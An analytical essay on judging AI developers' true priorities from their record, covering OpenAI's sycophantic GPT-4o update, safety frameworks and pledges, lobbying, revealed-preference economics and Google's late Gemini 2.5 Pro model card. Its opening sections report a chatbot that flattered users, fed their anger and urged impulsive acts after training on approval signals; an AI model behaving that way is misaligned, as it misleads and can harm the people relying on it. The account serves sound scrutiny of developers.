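# Inferring an AI developer's real priorities from its record rather than its statements

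## What outsiders want to know about an AI developer, and what they can see

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta say a great deal about how they mean to behave, in principles for their models, policies on dangerous capabilities, pledges to governments, testimony and interviews. Outsiders have to judge which of these stated principles a developer will hold to once keeping them means giving something up. They usually compare the principles with the developer's record, meaning what it has observably done, such as releasing or delaying a model, spending money, lobbying, or responding to an incident. Methods for inferring an organisation's goals from its conduct are older than the AI industry and come mostly from economics, cybernetics and the study of corporate self-regulation.

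A fairly small episode from 2025 shows the difficulty outsiders face. The 11 April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, lists preventing serious harm to users among OpenAI's goals, alongside deploying models that empower people and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage. It also discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* had already reported that aim when OpenAI expanded the document to 63 pages. Two weeks after the April edition, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

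OpenAI explained what went wrong within days, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers had added a new reward signal to training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before launch, the standard tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI could have held the update back because of the testers' impression, but it launched the update, began rolling it back three days later, and wrote that launching had been "the wrong call".

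OpenAI's explanation is that it mistook users' approval for a fair measure of quality. A harsher explanation is that companies also track approval because they want people to keep coming back, and that OpenAI let it outweigh a warning. The facts fit both, which is the identification problem discussed in a later section. OpenAI's staff also emphasized different causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the affair quotes one model designer who blamed a system message, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, and a manager who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. OpenAI's later conduct would help distinguish between the explanations, because the company promised to block future launches over such qualitative warnings even when the metrics are good. Outsiders can count the launches, but they can't count the blocked ones unless OpenAI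 reports them.

The gap between an AI developer's statements and its real priorities matters to people with different decisions to make. Two state laws, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, oblige developers of the most advanced models to put out a safety policy and keep to it, but Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the laws let the companies decide what the policies say and check their own compliance. Regulators therefore need to know which policies a company would keep if they conflicted with a launch date. Customers have a more personal stake, since OpenAI has said that many had started to use ChatGPT for intimate advice. Employees who object to a release want to know whether objections ever stop one. People who don't use the product also bear some of the risk.

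### Three questions inside "real priorities"

People who argue about a developer's real priorities are often answering different questions. One question is how much of one goal the developer will give up for another when it cannot have both. In a launch decision in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to trial users' approval than to its testers' unease. That single launch shows which consideration prevailed, but not how strong the unease would have had to be to outweigh the approval.

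Outsiders also want to know what a developer's leaders intend, but they rarely get direct evidence, and what they do get is hard to interpret. The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI concerned whether the company had stayed true to its nonprofit mission. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that jurors heard testimony about the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The jury sided with the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). A private journal is about the best evidence of intentions an outsider will ever get, and lawyers could still dispute what it meant. Sincere intentions can also make no difference to what a company does. OpenAI shipped a flattering chatbot, though nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone there wanted one.

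Outsiders also want to know what the company will do under future pressure. Its past trade-offs and present intentions offer only partial evidence, because the pressure may be greater next time and the people may be different. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that training frontier models takes so much outside money and computing power that even a company founded for safety must act like a profit maximiser to keep its backers. If they are right, the founders' sincerity is a poor guide to the company's conduct. That conduct also depends on who holds power later. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes a structure in which the co-founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, while a trust of financially disinterested outsiders generally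 elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this to mean that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust will afterwards. On that reading, predicting Anthropic's behaviour ten years out partly means predicting what trustees who are not yet known will do.

Safety commitments are mainly promises about the future, typically of the form "if our models can do X, we will not release them without safeguard Y". When a company publishes one, X is usually some way off, so the promise restricts the company very little. Until X arrives, a developer can easily keep the promise whether or not it means it. Years of good behaviour before that point are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and the occasions when a commitment conflicted with something the company wanted deserve the most attention.

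### Where the promises are

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google's its Frontier Safety Framework. Major developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to maintain such policies and keep to them, but each developer interprets the rules it writes. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher, who works with the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on these matters, read the framework as requiring safeguards at that rating against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the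 framework's standard. It replied to Gallagher that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models which could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear. Gallagher and OpenAI both had an interest in their own readings, and no independent body existed to choose between them before the model shipped.

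A developer publishes a system card, or model card, alongside a model to report its tests and safeguards. It is often the most detailed information outsiders get. The developer chooses what the card contains and, within legal requirements, when to publish it. OpenAI issues system cards for launches it considers big, and it considered the April 2025 update so minor that it did not announce it in advance.

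A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. The best-known set dates from 2023, when the White House obtained eight promises from leading AI companies, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Nobody had set up a way to monitor these promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched for public evidence that the 16 signatories had kept them, and gave the companies an average score of 53%. They caution that a company can keep its word and still score zero, because only one of the commitments required companies to publish what they did.

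### What shows and what stays inside

Much of the evidence outsiders can see comes from the developers. Anyone can see when a product was released and try it. System cards and safety frameworks are public, and because outside groups track changes to them, a company can no longer drop a promise without somebody noticing. All of this is useful, but the company had a chance to shape it before outsiders saw it.

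Law and litigation make other information public. American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, and the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* counted about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Some companies lobby for more oversight and some for less, so the total alone does not show which goal received more of the money. Election spending is larger and harder to trace. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts contributions from AI developers and a handful of rich individuals before the 2026 midterms at over $180 million, some of it to groups that do not name their donors.

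*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors section of Anthropic's prospectus is 69,800 words long, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, and warns that the company's own technology could endanger humanity. Mowshowitz came away from the same prospectus with nearly the opposite impression, that it treats extinction briefly and plays down how much the company would give up for safety. These readings can both be right, because a prospectus has to warn investors of whatever might cost them money and also persuade them to buy. The financial figures are harder evidence for an outsider. Mowshowitz finds $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, and those commitments give some indication of how much a slowdown would hurt the company.

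Staff departures are visible but hard to interpret, though people read a lot into them. People leave jobs for many reasons, and those with the most to say may not be free to say it, so silence from former employees doesn't prove they were content. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, under which a person promises not to speak ill of the company.

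Three things mostly stay inside, and they happen to be the ones an outsider would most like to have:

- **Rejected options.** A choice reveals a preference only against the alternatives, and companies seldom describe the launch they cancelled or the safer design they turned down. There are exceptions. The sycophancy post-mortem is one, and in September 2026 OpenAI said publicly that it would not release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported.
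- **Internal risk estimates.** A developer that thought a model harmless and a developer that thought it dangerous and released it anyway can leave identical public traces. The difference between error and indifference lies in what they believed beforehand.
- **Budgets.** Spending on safety would be a fair measure of priority if outsiders could see it. Future of Life Institute could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. In the White House study, weight security was the worst category of all, with an average of 17% and zero for 11 of the 16 companies. Yet security is also the area where a company has the best excuse for keeping quiet.

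This limits what any scorecard can establish. The institute's main finding is that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the leaders' reassuring public messages diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Seven outside experts did the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The institute admits that it had to assume official statements were true, and that it had trouble telling a company with bad practices from one that merely discloses little. The finding about rhetoric is better supported than the grades for safety practice, because the speeches and the lobbying are both largely public.

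### How far a piece of evidence should move anyone

Some of this evidence should change a reader's mind a good deal and some of it barely at all. The standard tool for telling which is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Take two crude hypotheses about a developer. Either it is "safety-first", and would give up serious money before breaking a safety commitment, or it is not. The rule for updating is then

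odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if safety-first ÷ chance of the evidence if not).

Every number in the table is invented, and the reader starts from even odds.

| What the outsider learns | Chance if safety-first | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes a safety pledge | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 1.125 to 1 (53%) |
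| It publishes no pledge | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 1 to 2 (33%) |
| It performs an expensive act of restraint | 40% | 10% | 4 | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| It performs no such act | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 2 to 3 (40%) |

The pledge is close to worthless as evidence because nearly every company makes one, whether or not it puts safety first. Declining to pledge is more revealing. The act of restraint is informative, even though most safety-first companies in the example never perform it, because a company with other priorities would usually be unwilling to make the sacrifice (economists call this a costly signal). It would take twelve independent pledges to match that one act, and pledges from the same company are far from independent. Legal changes also shift the ratio. Once a statute obliges every large developer to publish a safety framework, the chance of publication is near 100% under both hypotheses, so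 only the framework's contents can be informative.

Two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the company because they started with different odds. A sceptic who begins at 1 to 4 against the company and sees the same act of restraint ends at even odds, while the reader who began at even odds ends at 4 to 1 in its favour.

Nobody knows the real values of these percentages, and fewer than a dozen leading developers are too few to estimate them from frequencies. The tool is still useful because using it means asking how likely a company with other priorities was to do the same thing. Critics' catalogues tend to skip that question. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI, pairs statements by Anthropic and OpenAI with acts that seem to contradict them. For instance, it sets a warning of large-scale destruction within a few years beside lobbying against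 enforcement of safety standards in California. Each pair may be worth looking into, but a list of only mismatches omits the promises the companies kept and doesn't show how many mismatches a well-meaning company would accumulate over the same years.

The sycophancy episode is weak evidence by this test. A careless developer would probably have launched the update, but a careful one with good test results, happy trial users and no measure of flattery might well have launched it too. Either would have had reason to withdraw it after the complaints. The promise that followed was easy to make. If OpenAI stopped a launch because its testers were uneasy, despite excellent user numbers, that would be much stronger evidence.

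## Reading trade-offs from choices: the California highway study

A likelihood ratio measures how far one act should shift an outsider's opinion about a company. Economists have long tried to measure something more specific, the rate at which a chooser gives up one good thing to get another. Using a method called revealed preference, they infer what a chooser values from what it chose and what else it could have chosen. They devised the method to study shoppers and later applied it to government agencies, which are much more like AI developers.

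### What consistent choices prove

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers without claiming access to their minds. Under his condition, a shopper who buys bundle A when bundle B is affordable should never buy B when A is affordable. An economist needs only the prices and the quantities bought on several occasions to work out which of the other purchases the shopper could have afforded each time.

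Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967, and Hal Varian later named its condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If the shopper bought A when B cost no more, economists call A "directly revealed preferred" to B. They chain these comparisons together, so A over B and B over C puts A above C. Under GARP, if a chain puts A above C, the shopper must never have bought C when A was strictly cheaper.

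The table shows two invented companies. Each spends $10 million a quarter on safety testing and product work. In the first quarter a unit of testing costs $1 million and a unit of product work $2 million. In the second quarter the prices swap.

| | First quarter: bought | Cost then of its second-quarter bundle | Second quarter: bought | Cost then of its first-quarter bundle | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
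| Company A | 6 testing, 2 product | $8m | 4 testing, 2 product | $14m | Passes |
| Company B | 2 testing, 4 product | $8m | 4 testing, 2 product | $8m | Fails |

In the first quarter, company A could have bought its later bundle for $8 million but preferred a different one. By the second quarter, the earlier bundle cost $14 million, more than company A could spend, so we can't infer anything from its not buying that bundle again. In each quarter, company B passed over the bundle it bought in the other quarter, which would have cost $2 million less than the one it chose. Company B's two choices can't both come from a fixed ranking in which more is better.

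A finite set of purchases passes GARP exactly when some utility function fits it (Afriat's theorem). A utility function assigns a score to every possible bundle, and it fits if each purchase scored at least as high as anything else the buyer could have afforded. Passing therefore proves only that the buyer *could* have been pursuing one stable set of priorities, not that anybody had those priorities in mind. Many different utility functions usually fit the same purchases. A company with consistent priorities passes whether it cares nothing about safety or cares about little else. Failing doesn't prove confusion, since company B may have changed its priorities after a frightening incident between the two quarters.

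Passing GARP also means little if the choices could not have failed it. Two budgets can produce a contradiction only if each allows something the other rules out. If a company's budget grows so much that this year's money would cover anything it could have bought last year, its choices in those two years will pass whatever it buys. The leading AI developers have grown about that fast, so even complete accounts of their spending could reveal very few violations of GARP.

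### How McFadden studied the freeway routes

GARP also gives only a pass or fail, not a rate of exchange, and organisations often choose among a few large options rather than buying quantities at a price. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, addressed both problems by studying how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes. A 1975 companion paper with the same title contains the theory. Daniel McFadden, who later shared a Nobel prize for work on this kind of choice, recalled in his prize lecture that the research began when Phoebe Cottingham, a Berkeley graduate student, wanted advice on analysing thesis data about freeway routing.

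McFadden aimed to work backwards from the outcomes of the Division's decisions to an implicit rule, such that the Division behaved "as if" it were following that rule. Because the claim was only "as if", he did not need to show that any engineer had the rule in mind or that the Division's manuals contained it.

The model gives each possible route a score, which is a weighted sum of its features:

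score = (weight on cost × cost) + (weight on homes lost × homes lost) + ...

The route with the highest score doesn't always win, because officials respond to things that the analyst can't see. The model treats these as random, and in the standard version the chance of choosing route *i* is

P(*i*) = exp(score of *i*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the available routes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight on cost is −0.1 per million dollars and the weight on homes is −0.02 per home. A route that costs $50 million and destroys 100 homes scores −7. A cheaper route that costs $40 million and destroys 200 homes scores −8. The difference of 1 gives the more expensive route a 73% chance of being chosen. An analyst works backward from a long list of actual choices to find the weights that make those choices most probable. The ratio of the weights is the exchange rate. Here it is 0.02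 ÷ 0.1, or 0.2 million dollars per home, so the agency acts as if saving one home were worth $200,000. Only the ratio has this meaning, because the size of every weight also depends on how much of the decision the analyst attributes to chance.

McFadden used the method to investigate what form of benefit-cost calculation the Division followed, what value it implicitly put on indirect costs and benefits, and whether political factors influenced the routes. The answers can be compared with an official account of how routes are chosen. An agency that followed a textbook benefit-cost rule would treat a dollar of construction cost like a dollar saved by drivers, so the two weights should be equal in size. If political variables still help to predict the route once costs and benefits are in the model, the official criteria don't fully describe the decisions.

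### What a cancer case was worth to the EPA

Economists have applied the same approach to pesticides. US law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to weigh a suspect pesticide's risks against its economic benefits, crop by crop, and the agency published its analyses. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) covers 245 decisions made between 1975 and 1989, each on whether farmers could keep using one of 19 cancer-causing pesticides on one food crop. The EPA banned 39% of these uses.

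The EPA was more likely to impose a ban when risks were higher and less likely when growers would lose more, as the law intended. An extra $1 million in first-year losses lowered the chance of a ban by about one percentage point. Cropper and colleagues also tested whether the EPA instead banned everything above one risk level and nothing below another, whatever the cost. That theory did not explain the decisions significantly better than balancing risks against losses did. The EPA banned the fungicide captan on 44 fruits and vegetables, in some cases at very small estimated risks, presumably because growers would lose almost nothing.

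In the fullest version of the model, one cancer case a year among the people who apply a pesticide moved the score towards a ban by about 2.35, and $1 million of growers' losses moved it back by 0.066. Dividing the first weight by the second gives a price of about $35 million per case avoided. For people who eat the residues on food, the equivalent price was $60,000, nearly 600 times less.

The $35 million figure is less certain than it looks. The EPA seldom reported how many workers applied each pesticide to each crop, so the calculation assumes 10,000, although Cropper and colleagues put the usual range at a few dozen to a few thousand. Assuming 1,000 workers gives $355 million. The standard error is $19.5 million, so even with 10,000 workers the data are compatible with anything from about zero to over $70 million. Nearly half of the uses had no estimate of the workers' risk, and 65 of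 the 245 decisions concerned one pesticide, captan. It is much safer to conclude that the agency weighed risks against benefits than to say what dollar value it put on a life.

The gap between workers and consumers also has more than one possible explanation. Officials may have cared more about a small, identifiable group facing large individual risks. Or they may have discounted the consumer figures, which specialists knew were too high because they were based on the maximum legal residue on every acre of the crop. The bans fit both explanations, so they don't show whether officials were acting on a priority or on a belief about the figures.

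Resources' *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation* (1991), a summary by three of the researchers, reports that comments from environmental groups raised the chance of a ban by 49 percentage points. Comments from growers' organisations lowered it by 27 points, and comments from academics, who mostly sided with the growers, lowered it by 19. Some of this may reflect the merits of the case rather than lobbying, since environmental groups were more likely to comment when a pesticide endangered marine life.

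In the analysis of EPA decisions, a variable for Anne Burford's tenure as administrator had no significant effect of its own, even though environmentalists regarded her as hostile. But participation changed while she was in charge. No environmental group commented on any of the 75 decisions proposed during her tenure, and half of all the growers' comments came in those two years. An outsider trying to attribute the agency's conduct to its leader would have missed this change by looking only for her direct influence on decisions.

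Cropper and colleagues could not estimate the influence of pesticide manufacturers because the manufacturers commented on almost every decision. The method compares decisions where a factor was present with decisions where it was absent, or decisions where it was strong with decisions where it was weak. Similarly, if competition between AI developers bears on every launch, a record of launches can't show how much it matters.

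### Official values against implied ones

Sweden allows an unusually direct comparison between the values an organisation states and the values its choices imply. Its transport authorities use an official list of values, including 22.3 million kronor for a life saved. In *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, Eliasson and Lundberg (2010) examined 479 road and rail projects proposed for the national plan for 2010–2021. They had a stake in the result because they had chaired the committee responsible for the cost-benefit method. The planners' selections implied a higher value for freight than the official one and a lower value for traffic safety. Critics suspect AI companies of the same pattern, in which an organisation acts as though safety were worth less than its stated value. But the planners may have had reasons that the official values left out, such as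 doubts about the safety forecasts.

The same plan contained choices by two groups. The government picked 90 projects, with an average net benefit of 0.45 kronor per krona invested, barely above the 0.41 average for all the proposals. The projects that the planning bodies then added to the main plan averaged 0.91. Pooling the two sets would produce weights that described neither politicians nor planners. The same problem can arise in any organisation where several people or bodies decide. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015), in *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, found the same split in Swedish road decisions. Benefit-cost ratios strongly influenced civil servants but influenced politicians only weakly, and only for small projects.

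Fridstrom and Elvik (1997) applied the method in Norway. In *The barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities*, they studied how regional road officials ranked competing projects and concluded that costs and benefits had only a marginal effect. Their models explained a fairly small share of the rankings. The officials may have had no steady priorities, or they may have had priorities that nobody had measured. Eliasson and Lundberg describe a dispute over a similar Norwegian result, in which the road administration argued that formal analysis left out too many costs and benefits, while the researcher doubted that the regional agencies understood the analysis.

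### Putting a floor under the value of a delay

Outsiders rarely have hundreds of an AI company's decisions to study, but a single decision can still be informative if they know which alternatives were rejected. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) studied the plan for California's high-speed railway, which its designers knew would have to win a referendum. The researchers estimated how much each district would gain from the line and how strongly those gains affected its vote in 2008. They then compared the plan with alternative station locations. Rejected locations that would have raised total income but lost votes showed the least income those votes could have been worth to the planners, and rejected locations that would have won votes but lowered total income showed the most.

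The researchers concluded that the planners would give up as much as 0.89% of aggregate income for one more percentage point of the vote, based on the 2008 cost forecasts. With the more realistic 2022 forecasts, the figure falls to 0.14%. Both calculations use the same route, so the difference comes from its assumed cost.

The same reasoning applies to a decision about whether to release a model. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that a delay costs a developer $10 million a week and that safety tests will take six weeks. If the developer waits, it acts as if the tests were worth at least $60 million. If it ships without them, it acts as if they were worth less than $60 million. In general,

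- waiting implies: value of the tests ≥ weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay
- shipping implies: value of the tests < weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay

These are limits, not estimates. The developer that waited might have been willing to lose a billion dollars, and the one that shipped might have valued the tests at $59 million or at nothing. A second decision can narrow the range. If the developer that waited later refuses a 15-week delay for comparable tests, at the same weekly cost, it values them at between $60 million and $150 million. The most informative choices are therefore expensive delays that a company accepts and cheap ones that it refuses. OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users probably belongs in the second group, since spending a week looking into the testers' unease about such a minor update would presumably have cost little.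 This suggests that OpenAI put a low value on looking further, given what it understood at the time.

The calculation can mislead in several ways. The $60 million covers everything the company expected to gain by waiting, including fewer lawsuits, a better reputation and time to fix bugs, so it doesn't measure concern for the public. If the product wasn't finished anyway, the delay cost nothing and tells us nothing about the company's priorities. The relevant cost is the one the company expected. A developer that planned a two-week delay but ended up waiting six weeks had initially accepted a loss of $20 million, then had to decide each week whether to keep waiting. A company that shipped without waiting may simply have expected the tests to find nothing.

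### Sen's last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that choices can't be judged consistent or inconsistent without knowing what the chooser was trying to do. In his 1993 essay *Internal Consistency of Choice*, he imagined a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a fruit basket but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest's preference between an apple and nothing seems to reverse when a second apple is added, but both choices make sense for someone trying to be polite, since taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

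A menu can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, someone happily accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the guest would have learned something about the host.

The usual reply is to describe the options more fully. If "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another remains" count as separate options, the guest has a stable preference and the contradiction disappears. But this can make any behaviour look consistent, because nobody faces exactly the same option twice. The philosopher John Broome suggested limiting this by treating two options as different only if the difference gives a reason to prefer one over the other. That seems right to me as far as manners go, but it brings a judgement about good reasons into a method that Samuelson hoped would need only behaviour.

 

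AI developers face menus of this kind whenever a competitor moves first. Suppose a company holds back a model with some dangerous skill while no rival offers one, then releases it a month after a rival does. A critic will call this a reversal. The company can answer that being first to release the skill adds far more danger than being second, or that it learned something about the risk from the rival's uneventful launch. Both are real reasons by Broome's standard, but both are very convenient for the company. Its answer is more believable if it drew the distinction before the rival's launch and has kept to it even when doing so was against its interests.

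### What outsiders to AI companies lack

McFadden and the economists who followed had many similar choices to compare. The EPA made its 245 decisions under one statute, about one kind of product. But a leading AI developer releases only a few major models a year, each with different abilities and competitors. Sen's point leaves even fewer comparable launches, because every legitimate distinction between two launches is a reason not to treat them as alike.

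Researchers who studied highways and railways also knew the alternatives. They could map a route that an agency had rejected and estimate what it would have cost. But outsiders usually don't learn which options an AI developer rejected, such as a narrower release or another month of testing.

Measured costs are the hardest to replace. The EPA published estimates of what growers would lose from a ban, up to $227 million in the first year for the weedkiller alachlor on corn. Nobody publishes the weekly cost of delaying an AI model, and revenue is a poor substitute. A company with large sales may lose almost nothing from a week's delay if its customers keep paying for the old model, but a great deal if a rival launches that week. An outsider who guesses that a delay cost $10 million, when the company's own estimate was $1 million, will credit the company with ten times the sacrifice it knowingly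 made.

A developer could supply much of this without revealing how its models work. Before each launch, it could record the options it considered, what it expected to lose by waiting and its estimate of the risk, then publish the record later. Until a developer does this, the method works best on smaller decisions that recur in much the same form and have an obvious alternative, such as whether to publish a model card on launch day or weeks later.

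## One record, several explanations: Google's late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for free. It called the release "experimental", advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and published no model card. A six-page card followed on 16 April, 22 days later. The delay has at least four plausible explanations, and they imply very different things about Google's priorities.

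### What Google had promised

Google had promised such reports three times. In July 2023 it accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), including one to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". This covered any model more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, and the reports were to include the results of safety tests. In October 2023 Google also agreed to follow a G7 code of conduct with a similar reporting clause, as Nolan and Kahn recount in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025).

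On 21 May 2024 Google and 15 other organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain "how, if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in the assessments. They also agree to be open about how they did the assessments, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for reports or exempts experimental releases.

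Google gave two accounts of the missing card within two days. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". On 3 April, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the company considered the release experimental. The card later appeared with a "preview" version, which PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, describes as essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Google published a longer report in late June.

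On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter organised by PauseAI UK (2025). As Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), they asked Google to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the agencies and outside groups that test each model. In the reply Nolan quotes, Google said that it was meeting its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It did not rely on the word "experimental" in that reply. Google confirmed to TIME that the institute had no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before the March release.

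Judged by the wording of Google's promises, the complaint about lateness is weaker than it sounds, because Google missed no stated deadline. The complaint about outside testing is stronger. In April, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether British or American government evaluators had tested the model. Google didn't answer, although it had promised to explain this. It could still argue that a general description of its testing would be enough, because the promise doesn't call for a separate account of each model.

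### The cards since then

Google has been much more punctual since. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's public list, shows that the company last updated the Gemini 3 Pro card on 18 November 2025, the day it launched the model, so the card was out by then. Google says the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains more information than its earlier cards, and it published a separate report under its safety framework the same month. Mowshowitz still complained that Google had not named the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3.

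Google announced its next flagship on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Trusted cyber defenders got access first (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, 2026). The general release followed on 13 October, which is also the card's date in the list. Google published a post about the model's safety the same day (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). In 2025, by contrast, Transformer had pointed out that the announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro never used the word "safety". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

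Argon's card was on time by the definition of deployment in the parliamentarians' letter. If deployment began when the cyber defenders got access, we can't tell from the list whether the card was on time. The argument about "experimental" releases could therefore recur over releases with a different label.

### Four explanations of the delay

Google's critics think it ranked safety reporting below speed. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first and dominant had grown. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, said that companies that fail to keep even these basic promises "are clearly releasing models too quickly". The card's short length supports the critics, because Google said it had finished testing before the launch and so mostly had six pages left to write and approve.

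Google may instead have considered reporting a high priority but failed to get the document out. Large companies often finish a product before lawyers and managers have approved the paperwork. The spokesperson's use of the word "forthcoming" fits this explanation, as does the fact that later cards came out on time. But a delay in approval doesn't explain why Google would not tell a reporter whether a government had tested the model.

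A third possibility is that staff thought the model posed little danger, so a few weeks' delay would do no harm. According to the AI Agent Index, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed the company's thresholds for autonomy, for uplift (meaningful help to people attempting harm) or for reasoning that could let a model deceive its overseers. If staff already believed this in March, they could have cared a great deal about danger and still felt no urgency to publish the model card.

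Or Google may have understood its promises differently from its critics. In its April card, it said that a detailed technical report would follow once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. It apparently did not think experimental releases needed even a short card. The list of model cards has none for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released that model only as an experiment. This is some of the best evidence in Google's favour, because it suggests that the company already treated experimental releases differently before anyone complained about 2.5 Pro. But the distinction is also very convenient for Google, which decides which releases to call experimental, and the public could use 2.5 Pro freely despite that label.

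Google's rivals behaved much the same way that spring. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card, and published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 as thin as Google's. By July, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's published biological and chemical tests as moderately detailed, below Anthropic's and above DeepSeek, which had published none. A late or thin card in early 2025 therefore does little to distinguish Google from its competitors, though it may be evidence about the industry as a whole.

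### One policy, many goals

AI researchers have studied the general form of this difficulty. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program is designed to infer what a person wants from how they act, usually so that it can help them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what such a program can infer without information about how rational the person is.

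They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A policy, written π, specifies what the person does in every situation. A reward, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 according to how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns a reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and false belief. The three are related by

p(R) = π

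The observer sees only the behaviour π and has to recover both the planner p and the reward R. This is like having to name two numbers when told only that they multiply to 12. For any R, it is possible to construct a planner that ignores R and outputs π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

Suppose an invented company faces only two situations. When a rival has just launched a model, it publishes its own card late, and when the market is quiet it publishes on time. One pair that fits is a perfect maximiser whose reward is 1 for being late under pressure, 1 for being punctual in a quiet market and 0 for anything else. Now reverse both parts. The new reward is −1 for each thing the company did and 0 for each thing it didn't, and the new planner always picks the action with the *lowest* reward. It picks the same actions. The reversal works for every pair, since Armstrong and Mindermann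 define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

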